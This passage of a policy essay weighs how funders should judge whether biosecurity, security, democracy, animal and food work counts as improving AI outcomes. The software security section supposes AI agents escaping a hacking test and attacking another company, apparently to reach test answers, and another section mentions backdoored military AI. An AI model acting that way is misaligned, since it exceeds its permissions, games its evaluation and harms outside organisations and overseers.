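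The physical defences differ in how soon they would help. A government can stockpile respirators, which are useful as soon as an attack happens if people receive and wear them. Far-UVC lamps protect people before anyone notices an outbreak, but somebody first has to install them in a great many buildings. Respirators are probably the better choice for someone who expects advanced AI in two years, and lamps for someone who expects it in fifteen.

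The benefit of surveillance depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every four days, a warning that comes 12 days earlier lets the response begin when an eighth as many people are infected. But the warning is worth little if hospitals have no equipment and officials have no plan, so a funder can't estimate the contribution of a sewage-testing programme without looking at the other defences.

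### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and increasingly make their own with benchtop machines. To screen an order, a supplier verifies the customer and checks for dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule.

The US government issued a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. When it takes full effect in October 2027, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders above a minimum length. Benchtop machines will have to refuse jobs that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. The main gap, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, is that the policy doesn't cover privately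 funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The Initiative wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter calling for legislation. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. With this support, one more general campaign for screening would probably achieve little that wouldn't happen anyway.

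More specific projects may still contribute a lot. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also supported the laboratory trial. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The US government has given much of the job of running those tests to its standards agency, but only "subject to the availability of funding".

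Work on American screening rules could also affect other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the requirements could spread abroad because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. A supplier that never sells to Americans would have no such incentive.

Some of this work is directly about AI. Chan and colleagues describe research in which AI design tools produced variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening didn't reliably detect. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised screening methods caught many more of the variants. A topical criterion would include that project but exclude the routine work of persuading suppliers to screen their customers. But the improved methods don't help if an attacker can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

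### When knowledge stops being the bottleneck

Hayley Clatterbuck of Rethink Priorities argues that some biosecurity work should become more valuable as AI improves. She says that making the ingredients for a biological weapon harder to buy may be a good but not great bet today, because a lack of knowledge already stops most people. If AI removes that obstacle, restricting ingredients looks much better.

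An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 100 people who would like to cause a pandemic over some period, 2% have the knowledge, half of those can get the materials, and a tenth of those succeed at everything else. The expected number of attacks is 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, and restrictions that halve access to materials would prevent 0.05 attacks. If AI raised the share with the knowledge from 2% to 20%, the expected number of attacks would rise to 1 and the same restrictions would prevent 0.5, making them ten times as valuable.

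The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- **AI really does supply the missing knowledge.** If it raises the share only from 2% to 3%, the restrictions become 1.5 times as valuable, which may not change anyone's plans. The laboratory trial is a reason for caution here, because its participants had help from the best models of the time and hardly any completed the core tasks.
- **The restrictions keep working.** AI may help an attacker to get around screening as well as to understand biology. If the restrictions then prevent only a tenth of attacks instead of half, they prevent 0.1 attacks, which is twice the original figure and not ten times.
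- **The new attackers need suppliers.** An amateur with a chatbot has no laboratory contacts, so restrictions should stop more amateurs than experts. A well-funded group might already have equipment and materials. Clatterbuck's argument is weaker if, as Moulange thinks, better-prepared groups gain the most from AI.
- **Others don't fill the gap first.** The same news that makes restrictions more valuable also attracts governments and companies. If a funder's counterfactual share falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a tenfold increase in value becomes a 2.5-fold increase in the funder's contribution.

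When an attack needs several things at once and one of them becomes easier to get, restricting the others prevents more attacks than before, even with less favourable numbers.

The same multiplication applies to defences unrelated to materials. If respirators cut the deaths from each attack by a fifth, and AI makes attacks ten times as frequent, respirators also save ten times as many lives from attacks. Clatterbuck's argument is therefore a reason to move money from natural threats to engineered ones, but it doesn't settle whether a funder should choose screening or respirators.

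There is some risk of motivated reasoning, because almost anyone who works on biosecurity could argue that AI makes their existing project more important. It would be surprising if accounting for AI left everyone's priorities unchanged. It helps to estimate how much AI changes a project's value, since a project that AI has made twice as valuable may still be a worse choice than one that was ten times more valuable to begin with.

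### Mirror life

Mirror life is a harder case because AI isn't necessary to create it. Most biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, in which case it could cause infections that the body can't fight, or spread through ecosystems as an invasive species.

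Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Chan and colleagues report that scientists have built mirror versions of some proteins and parts of the cell's machinery, and that mirror bacteria may become possible within decades. In December 2024, scientists called for a moratorium until they understood the risks better. In July 2026, a footnote in a new US policy on high-risk research prohibited creating mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson (2026) notes this approvingly in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

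Experts expect that AI could help researchers overcome some of the remaining obstacles to making mirror bacteria. It currently gives only limited help, because there is little data on mirror molecules to train it on. A topical criterion would exclude mirror-life work. An origin criterion might include it on the grounds that AI will hasten the danger, but that is a forecast about future research tools, and mirror bacteria would be just as dangerous if people made them without AI. They fit poorly under "AI-enabled biorisks", the phrase 80,000 Hours uses in *Our strategy*.

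80,000 Hours gave its updated mirror-life material as an example of work that might qualify without being directly related to AI. A contribution criterion could include this work for at least two reasons. A mirror-bacteria outbreak while companies were building advanced AI could be so destructive that governments would no longer be able to supervise those companies. A successful ban could also give AI negotiators an example of scientists agreeing to stop developing a dangerous technology before anyone had built it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a technology is much easier to give up when hardly anyone is selling it, and mirror bacteria have no market remotely like the one for AI.

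A reasonable objection is that this is a roundabout way to justify pandemic prevention. If mirror bacteria could kill a large part of humanity, that is reason enough to prevent them, and an organisation that supports the work because of its effect on AI has its reasons backwards. The possible deaths are indeed the main reason for the work. An ordinary estimate of pandemic risk should also already include part of AI's influence. For example, if AI brings mirror bacteria ten years closer, the estimate should reflect that.

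A project's effect on AI outcomes can still change its rank. A funder might score a mirror-life project at 8 for the deaths it would prevent and a vaccine project with the same budget at 10. If their effects on the AI transition add 4 points to the mirror-life project and 1 to the vaccine project, the totals are 12 and 11, and the mirror-life project ranks higher. The added points must not include deaths the funder has already counted. If an organisation keeps separate AI and biosecurity funds, it is possible that neither team will calculate the total.

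If mirror bacteria are thirty years away and advanced AI is five, an outbreak can hardly disrupt the transition, and most of the extra 4 points disappear unless AI greatly speeds up the research. Less work has remained on American rules since July 2026, so a writer who wanted to contribute now might focus on countries without a prohibition, or on explaining to biologists which early steps to avoid.

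### Money for AI biology and for general defences

The clearest funding figures are for work that involves both AI and biology. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Some of that money is for faster research into medicines and vaccines rather than for preventing misuse.

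There is no equivalent total for respirators, far-UVC and surveillance. Governments fund this work from separate health, defence and research budgets, and much of the spending would happen without any concern about engineered pandemics. These figures therefore cannot show which kind of work has less money relative to its needs.

The lab shows that an AI connection can attract money from AI companies, which have an obvious interest in making their own products safer but less reason to pay for air disinfection in schools. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes remarks from the journal *Science* by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who regards DNA screening as necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more resources for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. A funder using a contribution criterion should consider those projects even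 if their proposals never mention AI, but should first check whether a health ministry was about to pay for them.

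## Can work further from AI qualify?

Nuclear and biological work deals with catastrophes that AI could help to cause. Animal advocacy, or research into how to feed people after a disaster, is further from AI, and some people in effective altruism now doubt that such work is worth doing at all. Researchers at Rethink Priorities wrote this doubt out as an argument so that they could criticise it:

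1. The value of the future passes through the AI transition, and work in other fields has no significant effect on the future by any other route.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety and alignment research, helps the transition go well.

It would follow that only direct AI work is effective. Rethink Priorities admits that this wording is too strong, since someone can think AI is the most important problem without thinking that everything else is useless. But some people come close to saying it. Some expect aligned AI to end malaria and factory farming anyway. Others expect misaligned AI to kill everyone, in which case nothing else will have mattered. A third group thinks AI will change the world so much that charities should save their money and make new plans afterwards.

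### Does the whole future depend on the transition?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and his colleague Fin Moorhouse give one reason to take the first premise seriously. They argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while on current trends they expect AI research effort to grow at least 25-fold a year once it has caught up with the human total. A century of progress in a few years would affect almost anything a charity does.

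Rethink Priorities objects that the premise treats the AI transition as a single event ending in either utopia or extinction. If the transition is instead a long series of changes that arrive at different times in different places, other work can still affect the future independently. It cites Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that one of three things would almost certainly happen by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a world government with a monopoly of major weapons. None of them happened, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter. But this is only one failed prediction, and the world may have been lucky.

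Factory farming shows how hard it is to judge which problems AI would solve. Rethink Priorities thought that even if AI invented cheap cultured meat, companies would need years to build the factories. A commenter replied that investors made rich by AI could pay to build many factories at once, perhaps within a couple of years. Rethink Priorities conceded the point about factories, but still expected social and legal barriers to stop many people from switching to cultured meat. So even someone optimistic about the technology may think that campaigns against factory farming are still needed.

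80,000 Hours doesn't hold the strict first premise either. Qureshi wrote that it would be arrogant to claim that the most pressing problems are definitely all downstream of powerful AI.

### Undercut or outweighed?

Even if AI will decide most of the future's value, the second premise ignores the good a project does before then. An insecticide-treated malaria net lasts about three years, so AI can reduce the benefit of a net hung today only by transforming the world within that time. In the forum discussion *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, one proponent of putting alignment first agreed that malaria donations would be worthwhile if aligned AI were certain to eradicate disease soon, but preferred alignment work because nobody knows whether AI will be aligned.

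A slower project loses more of its value, but rarely all of it. Suppose the benefits of a farming campaign would arrive evenly over 20 years, and there is a 50% chance that AI will make the campaign irrelevant after five years, either by solving the problem or by killing everyone. The campaign would keep all its value in half of the cases and a quarter of it in the other half, or 62.5% on average.

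Rethink Priorities points out that the uncertainty used to argue for waiting until things settle down could make today's AI work obsolete as well. Fields also lose experienced people when work stops, and might need them during the transition.

The main reply to Rethink Priorities' article was that it answered the wrong argument. A commenter agreed that much non-AI work keeps its value, but thought that AI work almost always outweighs it. In the example, suppose an AI project was ten times as good as the farming campaign to begin with. If AI's progress leaves the project's value unchanged and the campaign keeps 62.5% of its own, the project is now 16 times as good. Learning that the campaign keeps that much value then gives a donor no reason to fund it. Rethink Priorities had left this comparison out because it was too big a question for one article.

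The commenter is right that this comparison matters more to anyone with money to allocate. But "almost always outweighed" covers a great many projects, and nobody in the discussion had estimates for more than a few. Another commenter suggested that AI might cut the value of other work by 50–90%, which would still justify moving a lot of money. Rethink Priorities didn't want to replace one general rule with another, because AI can also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of a decision, either of which would make some existing work more valuable.

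### Does only direct AI work help?

The third premise depends on what "direct" means. If it means anything that makes AI go better, the premise is true by definition but excludes nothing that helps. Animal advocacy, for example, would count as AI work wherever it improved AI outcomes. If "direct" means work whose subject is AI, the premise implies that choosing projects by topic and choosing them by contribution would select the same projects, which is probably false.

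A topical link to AI doesn't guarantee that work will contribute to good AI outcomes. Rethink Priorities notes that people worried about AI's dangers have founded and funded companies that sped up its development. Work without that link may still help. Someone who wants AI to have good values needs to know what good values are, and much of that research has nothing to do with computers. The networks that countries build to respond to pandemics might also be useful in an AI emergency. More speculatively, Rethink Priorities suggests that prosperous and resilient countries would find it easier to cooperate over AI.

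Rethink Priorities doesn't claim that any of these is the *most* effective way to improve AI outcomes. A weaker third premise could therefore still be true: that direct work usually improves the transition more for the same money. This is plausible, but it can't justify a rule that excludes all other work without assessing it.

The commenter who raised outweighing also doubted that many projects look substantially better when AI is taken into account. Rethink Priorities offered two examples of projects that do: restricting the ingredients for biological weapons, and banning some future farming technology that AI would make both more profitable and crueller. In both, AI makes the harm bigger or more likely, but the remedy still works. Few projects have both features, so the commenter is probably right about most projects.

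However, a project only has to contribute more than the next AI project a funder would otherwise support, even if it looks no better than it did before AI. A funder who has already paid for the ten best alignment proposals should compare the best outside project with the eleventh proposal. A third commenter thought people would be too quick to ask whether their current work was useless, when they should ask whether something else would do much more good. That question applies to each of the four cases below.

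### Software security

Suppose a developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack. Some of them escape the test environment and attack another company over the internet, perhaps because they expect to find the test answers there.

At that point the developer's own precautions have failed, so the other company's security is the next barrier. Good monitoring there can limit the damage, and if staff notice the intrusion and trace it, the developer may learn from them that its agents have escaped. A topical criterion would exclude most of this security work, since a flaw in an old file server has nothing to do with AI.

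The main weakness is that an intruder can choose its target. Suppose an escaped agent can try 20 organisations and has an independent 10% chance of getting into each, so it has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. Making one organisation perfectly secure reduces this only to 86%. Halving its chance of getting into each one, perhaps by fixing a component that all 20 use, reduces it to 64%.

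A funder should therefore look for widely shared software, or for the few targets where a break-in would be especially dangerous, such as companies that rent out enough computing power to run copies of an escaped AI system. Large companies already pay to protect themselves, so the funder's money is likely to make the most difference for free software that a few volunteers maintain. AI tools will help both attackers and defenders, and work on finding flaws should include getting someone to install the fixes.

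### Democratic safeguards

A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could remove this check. An automated army and bureaucracy could obey one person completely, and a plotter might take over automated forces through a hidden backdoor or a cyberattack, without having to persuade any soldiers.

Some safeguards are plainly about AI, such as a rule that military AI systems must refuse unlawful orders, with independent tests for secret loyalties. Enforcing that rule takes courts willing to decide against a government, legislators who can see secret contracts, and limits on emergency powers. People who work on these institutions may never mention AI, but the safeguard could fail without their work.

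The weakest part of the argument is whether these safeguards would still bind a leader who no longer needs other people. A court order works partly because officers and civil servants will carry it out, so it may have very little effect once machines have replaced them. These safeguards therefore contribute most if they are in place before governments automate their forces, and if they affect what governments buy.

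The contribution also varies greatly by country. Strengthening judicial review of military contracts in the United States could matter a lot, because American companies build many of the most capable systems. Raising turnout in a country with no major AI developer and a small army probably contributes little, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons. Some measures can also backfire. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that AI surveillance could help catch people plotting a coup, but could also help an authoritarian government find dissidents.

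### Animal advocacy

Whether the treatment of animals counts as an AI outcome depends on how broadly an organisation defines the term. If only avoiding human catastrophe counts, almost all animal advocacy is out of scope. 80,000 Hours said under its 2025 announcement that its definition of impact includes non-human sentient beings, so it can't dismiss the possibility that AI will make factory farming larger and more efficient.

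Rethink Priorities argues that an AI aligned with most people's present preferences wouldn't necessarily try to end factory farming. It suggests that advocates could change this by adding more information about animals' moral importance to the text that AI systems learn from, and by persuading the people who control AI to use it in ways that are better for animals.

The weakest step in the first route is from text to model behaviour. One charity's reports are a tiny part of the text developers use to train a model, and later training may override whatever the model learned from them. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by training two small models on text that differs only in how it discusses animals, then comparing the advice each gives a farmer. If the difference in advice disappeared after the usual later training, the first route would look unpromising.

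The second route is shorter. AI companies write documents on how their models should behave, and an advocate might persuade one company to include something about animal suffering. The most likely obstacle is that the company won't want to annoy its customers, most of whom eat meat. A campaign for larger hen cages is much further from AI than either route. It helps hens now, but would affect AI only if it changed attitudes widely enough to influence developers, lawmakers or the text models are trained on.

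### Food after a catastrophe

A large nuclear war, volcanic eruption or asteroid impact could fill the upper atmosphere with enough smoke, ash or sulphur to ruin harvests for years. Some researchers study how to feed people if that happens, for example by farming seaweed or turning plant fibre into sugar. If famine would otherwise bring down governments, this work could leave calmer and more capable governments in charge of AI afterwards.

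The work improves AI outcomes only if the disaster comes before advanced AI, governments use the research, and the food prevents a collapse that would have made AI go worse. The first condition is doubtful for nuclear war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a catastrophic nuclear winter as unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals, though much more likely if arsenals became many times larger.

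To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance of nuclear war before advanced AI and a 10% chance that such a war would ruin harvests worldwide. Suppose also that the research would prevent a collapse in 5% of the cases where harvests are ruined, that a collapse would destroy 30% of the value of a good AI outcome, and that the funder's counterfactual share is 0.9. The contribution is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.00007. For the same budget, this is a little over a quarter of the 0.00025 for alignment research in the earlier worked example, but more than seven times the figure for the minor paper on AI and nuclear weapons.

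So food research might clear a modest threshold, though doubting one of the steps can easily cut the figure tenfold. The calculation also leaves out the people the food would save from starvation, who are the main reason to do the work. A funder who cares about them shouldn't need an argument about AI.

### Global health as a contrast

It is difficult to see how malaria nets would contribute to good AI outcomes. Most malaria deaths occur in African countries that have little say in how companies build AI. Fewer deaths might make countries richer, richer countries might cooperate more, and cooperation might improve AI policy, but the effect would weaken at each step.

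The 80,000 Hours writer who thought that halving malaria deaths wouldn't make AGI more likely to be aligned also said there was still a strong case for saving those lives, because people's lives matter. The writer added that the value of global health work is largely in its direct effects. This seems the right way to treat work that doesn't qualify. Its supporters can defend it on its own merits, and an organisation focused on AI can leave it to others without calling it useless.

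A staff member at the Against Malaria Foundation took a similar view in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*. They said that the date of AGI made no difference to their daily work of making net distribution more efficient and transparent, and that AGI didn't help with that yet.

Some work for poor countries could still qualify. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, recommends thinking about how to structure the AI transition so that it benefits the global poor as much as possible. A proposal to share the profits of automation with countries that have no AI companies would be in scope if a good outcome includes a fair distribution of wealth, but distributing bed nets in those countries would not be.

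### A longer list of ways for AI to go badly

The broader the idea of a good outcome, the more kinds of work can contribute to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that everything depends on aligning AI, which will then deal with the rest. They call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled would significantly affect the value of present and future life. Examples include loss of control to AI, new weapons, dictatorship, and AI systems that might have feelings and interests.

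Space law is perhaps the least expected item. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever first built industry elsewhere in the solar system could come to dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. International rules on claiming resources in space would then affect who holds power after the transition. A lawyer who works on such rules today may never use a language model, but her work could be in scope on the broad reading. It probably falls outside a reading limited to preventing near-term catastrophe.

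MacAskill turned this agenda into a proposal for the effective altruism movement. He counted five areas in its current focus: global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk, and "meta" work such as building the movement. His illustrative new list has 16. The additions include AI character (how systems should behave in the many situations they meet), the political rights of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, and preserving democracy. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside its classic areas for now, and 30% or more later.

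Most of the work that the broad reading adds is about AI, so a topical criterion would already include it. The broad reading changes scope most for an organisation that had equated "AI going well" with alignment. It adds less work on subjects other than AI, though democracy and space are clear examples.

MacAskill thinks that AGI-related areas other than technical alignment and biological risk together matter at least as much as those two. He accepts that this may not convince someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely. The newer areas also have few organisations to join, and the work is less valuable if AGI is only three years away. A reader replied that the movement should be careful about moving people away from work they had experience in. MacAskill answered that some of the new areas might come to nothing, but he was confident that not all would.

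Another forum post, *Preparing despite uncertainty*, argues that many of these challenges will appear in weaker but still dangerous forms even if AGI doesn't arrive this decade. It also argues that neglecting them would leave societies less able to handle AGI when it comes. If so, some of this work is a reasonable choice for an organisation that is unsure when AGI will arrive.

### What can't wait for later AI systems

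One way to shorten a list this long is to remove problems that can be left to future AI. If aligned AI far more capable than people is coming, it could write space law or design food factories better than anyone can now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons not to leave a problem to such systems. The problem may arise before they exist, or it may be solvable only if people begin before AI progress becomes explosive.

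Agreements to share power are an example of the second. Governments may accept limits before they know who will be ahead, but the eventual leader would have much less reason to. Slow institutions are another, because parliaments and courts won't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of the 20th century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

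The test gives different answers for the cases above:

| Work | Will the problem arrive first? | Does the solution need an early start? |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Probably: human hackers already break into such systems, so an AI needn't outdo people to do the same | Partly: later AI could repair old software quickly, if an attack hasn't already done serious harm |
| Democratic safeguards | Quite possibly: a loyal automated army doesn't require superintelligence | Yes: someone who has seized power won't agree to limits on it |
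| Animal advocacy | Yes for farming today, unclear for farming that AI expands | Yes if early decisions fix which beings count, otherwise much less so |
| Food after a catastrophe | Only if the catastrophe comes soon | Partly: plans and equipment must exist beforehand, but later AI could improve them |
| Malaria nets | Yes: children are dying now | Yes: nobody can save them later |

Work passes the test if people can't postpone it, whether or not it makes AI go better. Distributing malaria nets passes easily, even though it contributes almost nothing to AI outcomes. An organisation that chooses work by its contribution to good AI outcomes therefore also needs to estimate that contribution.

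A project that fails the test can still have a part worth doing now. Detailed rules for mining asteroids can probably wait for AI advisers, but a short treaty against seizing asteroids by force may not be possible once one country is able to seize them. Similarly, a food charity could postpone engineering better factories and spend this year finding out which officials would have the authority to ration grain.

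## How can each criterion mislead the people who apply it?

The estimate for food research, 0.00007, is the product of five guesses. If no nuclear war happens, nobody will find out whether the guesses were accurate. Most estimates of a contribution to good AI outcomes have this problem, because they concern rare events that the work is meant to prevent.

### Estimates that nobody can check

Suppose a funder makes 50 grants, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them prevents one is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95%, so the funder's record would usually be the same as if all 50 grants had been worthless. Even a success might go unnoticed, because people would see only that no catastrophe happened.

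The errors probably lean towards optimism, because applicants supply many of the inputs. *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 704 applicants, reviewers and panel members, run through Flanders' main research funder. About 75% admitted to overstating their confidence in a proposal's predictions at least sometimes, and 28% said they did so regularly. In the food example, overstating each of the first four inputs by half would make the answer about five times too high, though no single exaggeration would look outrageous.

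Within a year or two, staff can check the early steps, such as whether a ministry adopted a rationing plan or an AI company changed its tests. A funder that writes down a probability for each of these steps can later check whether the steps it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But these checks don't test whether an adopted plan leads to a better AI outcome, which is usually the step people disagree about most.

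### Causal chains that could justify almost anything

People applying the contribution criterion can link almost any project to good AI outcomes through a chain of causes, so the existence of such a chain is no evidence in a project's favour. Someone could argue for a grant to a youth football league because sport keeps some teenagers in school, a few of them become engineers, some engineers go into AI safety, and their research makes a catastrophe less likely. Each step is true of some people, but someone could make a similar argument for a library or a motorway.

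Numbers help when they are available. If the league reaches 1,000 teenagers, keeps 2% of them in school, 5% of those become engineers and one engineer in 500 goes into AI safety, the grant produces an expected 0.002 safety researchers. Paying one safety researcher's salary would do far more. But nobody has figures like these for constitutional law or animal advocacy, and someone who wants a bigger answer can choose a more generous guess at each step or add a second way the grant might lead to AI safety work.

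An easy check is to have a colleague write the best case for a randomly chosen rejected project. If that case is about as convincing as the original one, the original deserves little weight.

### Work that might make things worse

A briefing that convinces a defence minister that AI could decide future wars might lead her to support safety rules or to demand a faster military programme. If an analyst thinks the good effect, worth +10 units, has a 55% chance and the bad effect, worth −10, has a 45% chance, the expected value is +1. A colleague who reverses the two probabilities gets −1 from the same evidence.

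Staff should record the good and bad cases separately, because the +1 on its own looks like a small, safe benefit. Separate records also show them when more research would be worthwhile. If interviews with former officials could establish whether the briefing would help or harm, the funder would pay for it only in the 55% of cases where it helped, and the expected value would rise from 1 to 5.5. Real interviews would reveal much less, but they are cheap. For some questions, such as whether a war that delayed AI would make it safer, staff may not be able to learn anything useful in time.

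### Finding that one's existing work helps AI too

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis (2016) imagines a man who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend says that she cares more about human welfare, he answers that the opera is best for that too. Both claims could be true, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, and a likelier explanation is that he loves opera.

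Although Lewis accepts that good things often go together, the best project by one measure is rarely the best by another, partly because taking one goal to the extreme usually means giving up some of the other, and partly through chance. Suppose 100 projects have bell-curve scores for reducing animal suffering and for improving AI outcomes, with a fairly generous correlation of 0.5 between the two. The best project for animals would score about 2.5 standard deviations above average on reducing animal suffering. Its expected score on AI outcomes would be only about 1.25 standard deviations above average, which roughly ten of the 100 projects would beat.

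The warning sign is that an organisation learns something that should matter greatly to its work, such as that AGI may be close, and changes its reasons but not its programme. Lewis thinks supporters in such cases tend to point out that their work has some benefit by the new standard and that working directly on the new goal is speculative, without comparing the two. He also proposes a test for animal charities that justify their work by its effect on the far future. If that effect were the work's main value, they would choose the campaigns that maximise it, but they usually recommend the same campaigns as before. Similarly, a charity that claimed to be improving AI's values would be expected to move its staff towards AI developers.

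One of Rethink Priorities' commenters similarly feared that people would use its defence of work outside AI to justify small changes to what they were already doing. A respirator charity that adds a paragraph about AI-enabled pandemics to its website but otherwise carries on as before may be an example. Rethink Priorities acknowledged the risk and replied that it didn't want to push people into the opposite mistake.

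AI organisations are open to the same suspicion. In the LessWrong discussion of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, a commenter observed that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the site partly to persuade people that funding safe AI was the best use of money, and that much of the reasoning on the site reached that conclusion whatever its starting point. The commenter didn't necessarily disagree with the conclusion, but found the pattern a little concerning.

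None of this shows that a particular project is bad. Lewis says that a biased person can still be right, and admits that he has made suspicious arguments of this kind himself, for global poverty. He also finds convergence much less surprising when the claim is weaker than "best". That matters for scope because a project only has to clear a threshold, which a very good biosecurity project might well do. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a quickly written reply, goes further, arguing that it would be unsurprising if the best projects for people who give great weight to the far future were also the best for everyone else, though it doesn't try to show that they are.

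One of Lewis's readers, who ran a charitable giving organisation, pointed out that the organisers of public debates often asked her to defend her own cause. She might seem to be rationalising when she was only doing what they had asked. A funder can allow for this by also asking applicants for the best case against their project.

### What a topical criterion misses and lets in

Staff who use a topical criterion avoid most of these estimates, but they can make mistakes without noticing. They reject proposals to maintain shared software, screen DNA orders or stockpile respirators before reading them properly, so they never learn how good the proposals were. A failed AI grant is easier to notice, because somebody has to write a final report on it.

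Criteria based on a topical link to AI also let in work that achieves little or does harm. A method that makes AI agents more reliable could prevent accidents, or it could help a company sell its agents sooner and give them more power. Koehler describes a similar danger for job seekers, who may accept a post because it has "AI safety" in the name without asking what would actually help.

A topical link to AI is a proxy for contribution to good AI outcomes, and proxies tend to get worse once money depends on them. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's account of research funding, describes this happening to publication records and detailed work plans. Funders adopted them as signs that a project would produce knowledge, but applicants then began to optimise them for their own sake. A topical link is even easier to optimise than a publication record, because an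 applicant can add "AI" to a title in seconds, while a publication record takes years to build.

### Do applicants relabel their projects?

There seems to be no published case of applicants relabelling unrelated projects as AI work to win a grant. This is only weak evidence that relabelling is rare. *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, an earlier article by three of the four researchers behind the Flemish survey, notes that hardly anyone has studied most of the practices it discusses. Applicants who relabel successfully also have no reason to say so, and the funder may never find out.

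Other fields have better evidence that researchers adapt to funders. Meirmans (2024), in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, analysed written comments from 53 researchers in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Many said that researchers tailor their topics and methods to what they think will get funded. One wrote that groups sometimes submit large proposals to generate income and spend only a small part of the money on the research that interests them. These comments show that researchers recognise the practice, but not how common it is.

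Adaptation can also go deeper than wording. From interviews with physicists in Australia and Germany, Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, concluded that it affects the content of research. Two studies of publications disagree about how much:

- Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, compared 10,475 British grant recipients. Those with grants on themes chosen by the funder changed their research interests more than those who had proposed their own aims, but both groups tended to drift back when the money ran out.
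- RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* looked at Norwegian and Swiss grants and found no clear evidence that targeted money produced larger shifts. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a more distinctive topic, while the same researchers' wider output changed less. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but so would a genuine side project.

An AI funder might therefore get a few years of real AI research from a newcomer without gaining a long-term AI researcher. Even if the change of subject is sincere, the research may have less impact. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that this may happen when targeted money draws people away from familiar areas. However, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* reports that many researchers have switched into safety and produced impactful work.

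A topical label can depend closely on a project's wording. The US National Institutes of Health uses software to sort its grants into more than 300 categories according to their text. In 2025, it told staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from some grants before releasing more money. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tracks continuing projects in the category for minority health research. Among projects with unchanged summaries, 99.4% stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, though these projects were still funded.

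These edits removed a label, whereas an applicant to an AI funder would want to add one, but software that reads only the text could misclassify projects in either case. Reviewers compared old and new summaries for 70 of the projects that had dropped the name and found that 49 had also recast aims concerning the population. Xie and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from the edited record whether the research changed too.

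*Science under Threat?* (2026) tried to distinguish changes in vocabulary from changes in subject among economists. Economists at universities that depended more on federal money used politically sensitive words less often. About half of the decline within the United States came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, and half from other papers, which suggests that some economists changed their subject while others changed their vocabulary. To tell which has happened in an AI proposal, a funder has to read the methods and budget as well as the summary.

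### Why screen by topic at all?

A topical criterion is still a sensible way to save time. Staff can apply it in minutes, and applicants can apply it themselves before working for a month on a proposal. Open Philanthropy listed the research topics it wanted in its call, asked for only 300 words at first, and aimed to reply to strong applicants within two weeks. Under a pure contribution criterion, an applicant with a project on space law would have to guess how the funder thinks power will be distributed after AGI.

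Staff also judge work more accurately in fields they know. Someone who has spent five years on machine learning can spot a weak alignment experiment, but may be impressed by a mediocre plan for testing sewage. A topical rule is also hard to evade by argument. An eloquent applicant can always add a step to the causal chain linking a project to good AI outcomes, but will have more trouble convincing reviewers that a project on ultraviolet lamps is about AI. Relabelling the project works mainly on reviewers who don't read the application closely.

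### How much a screen saves

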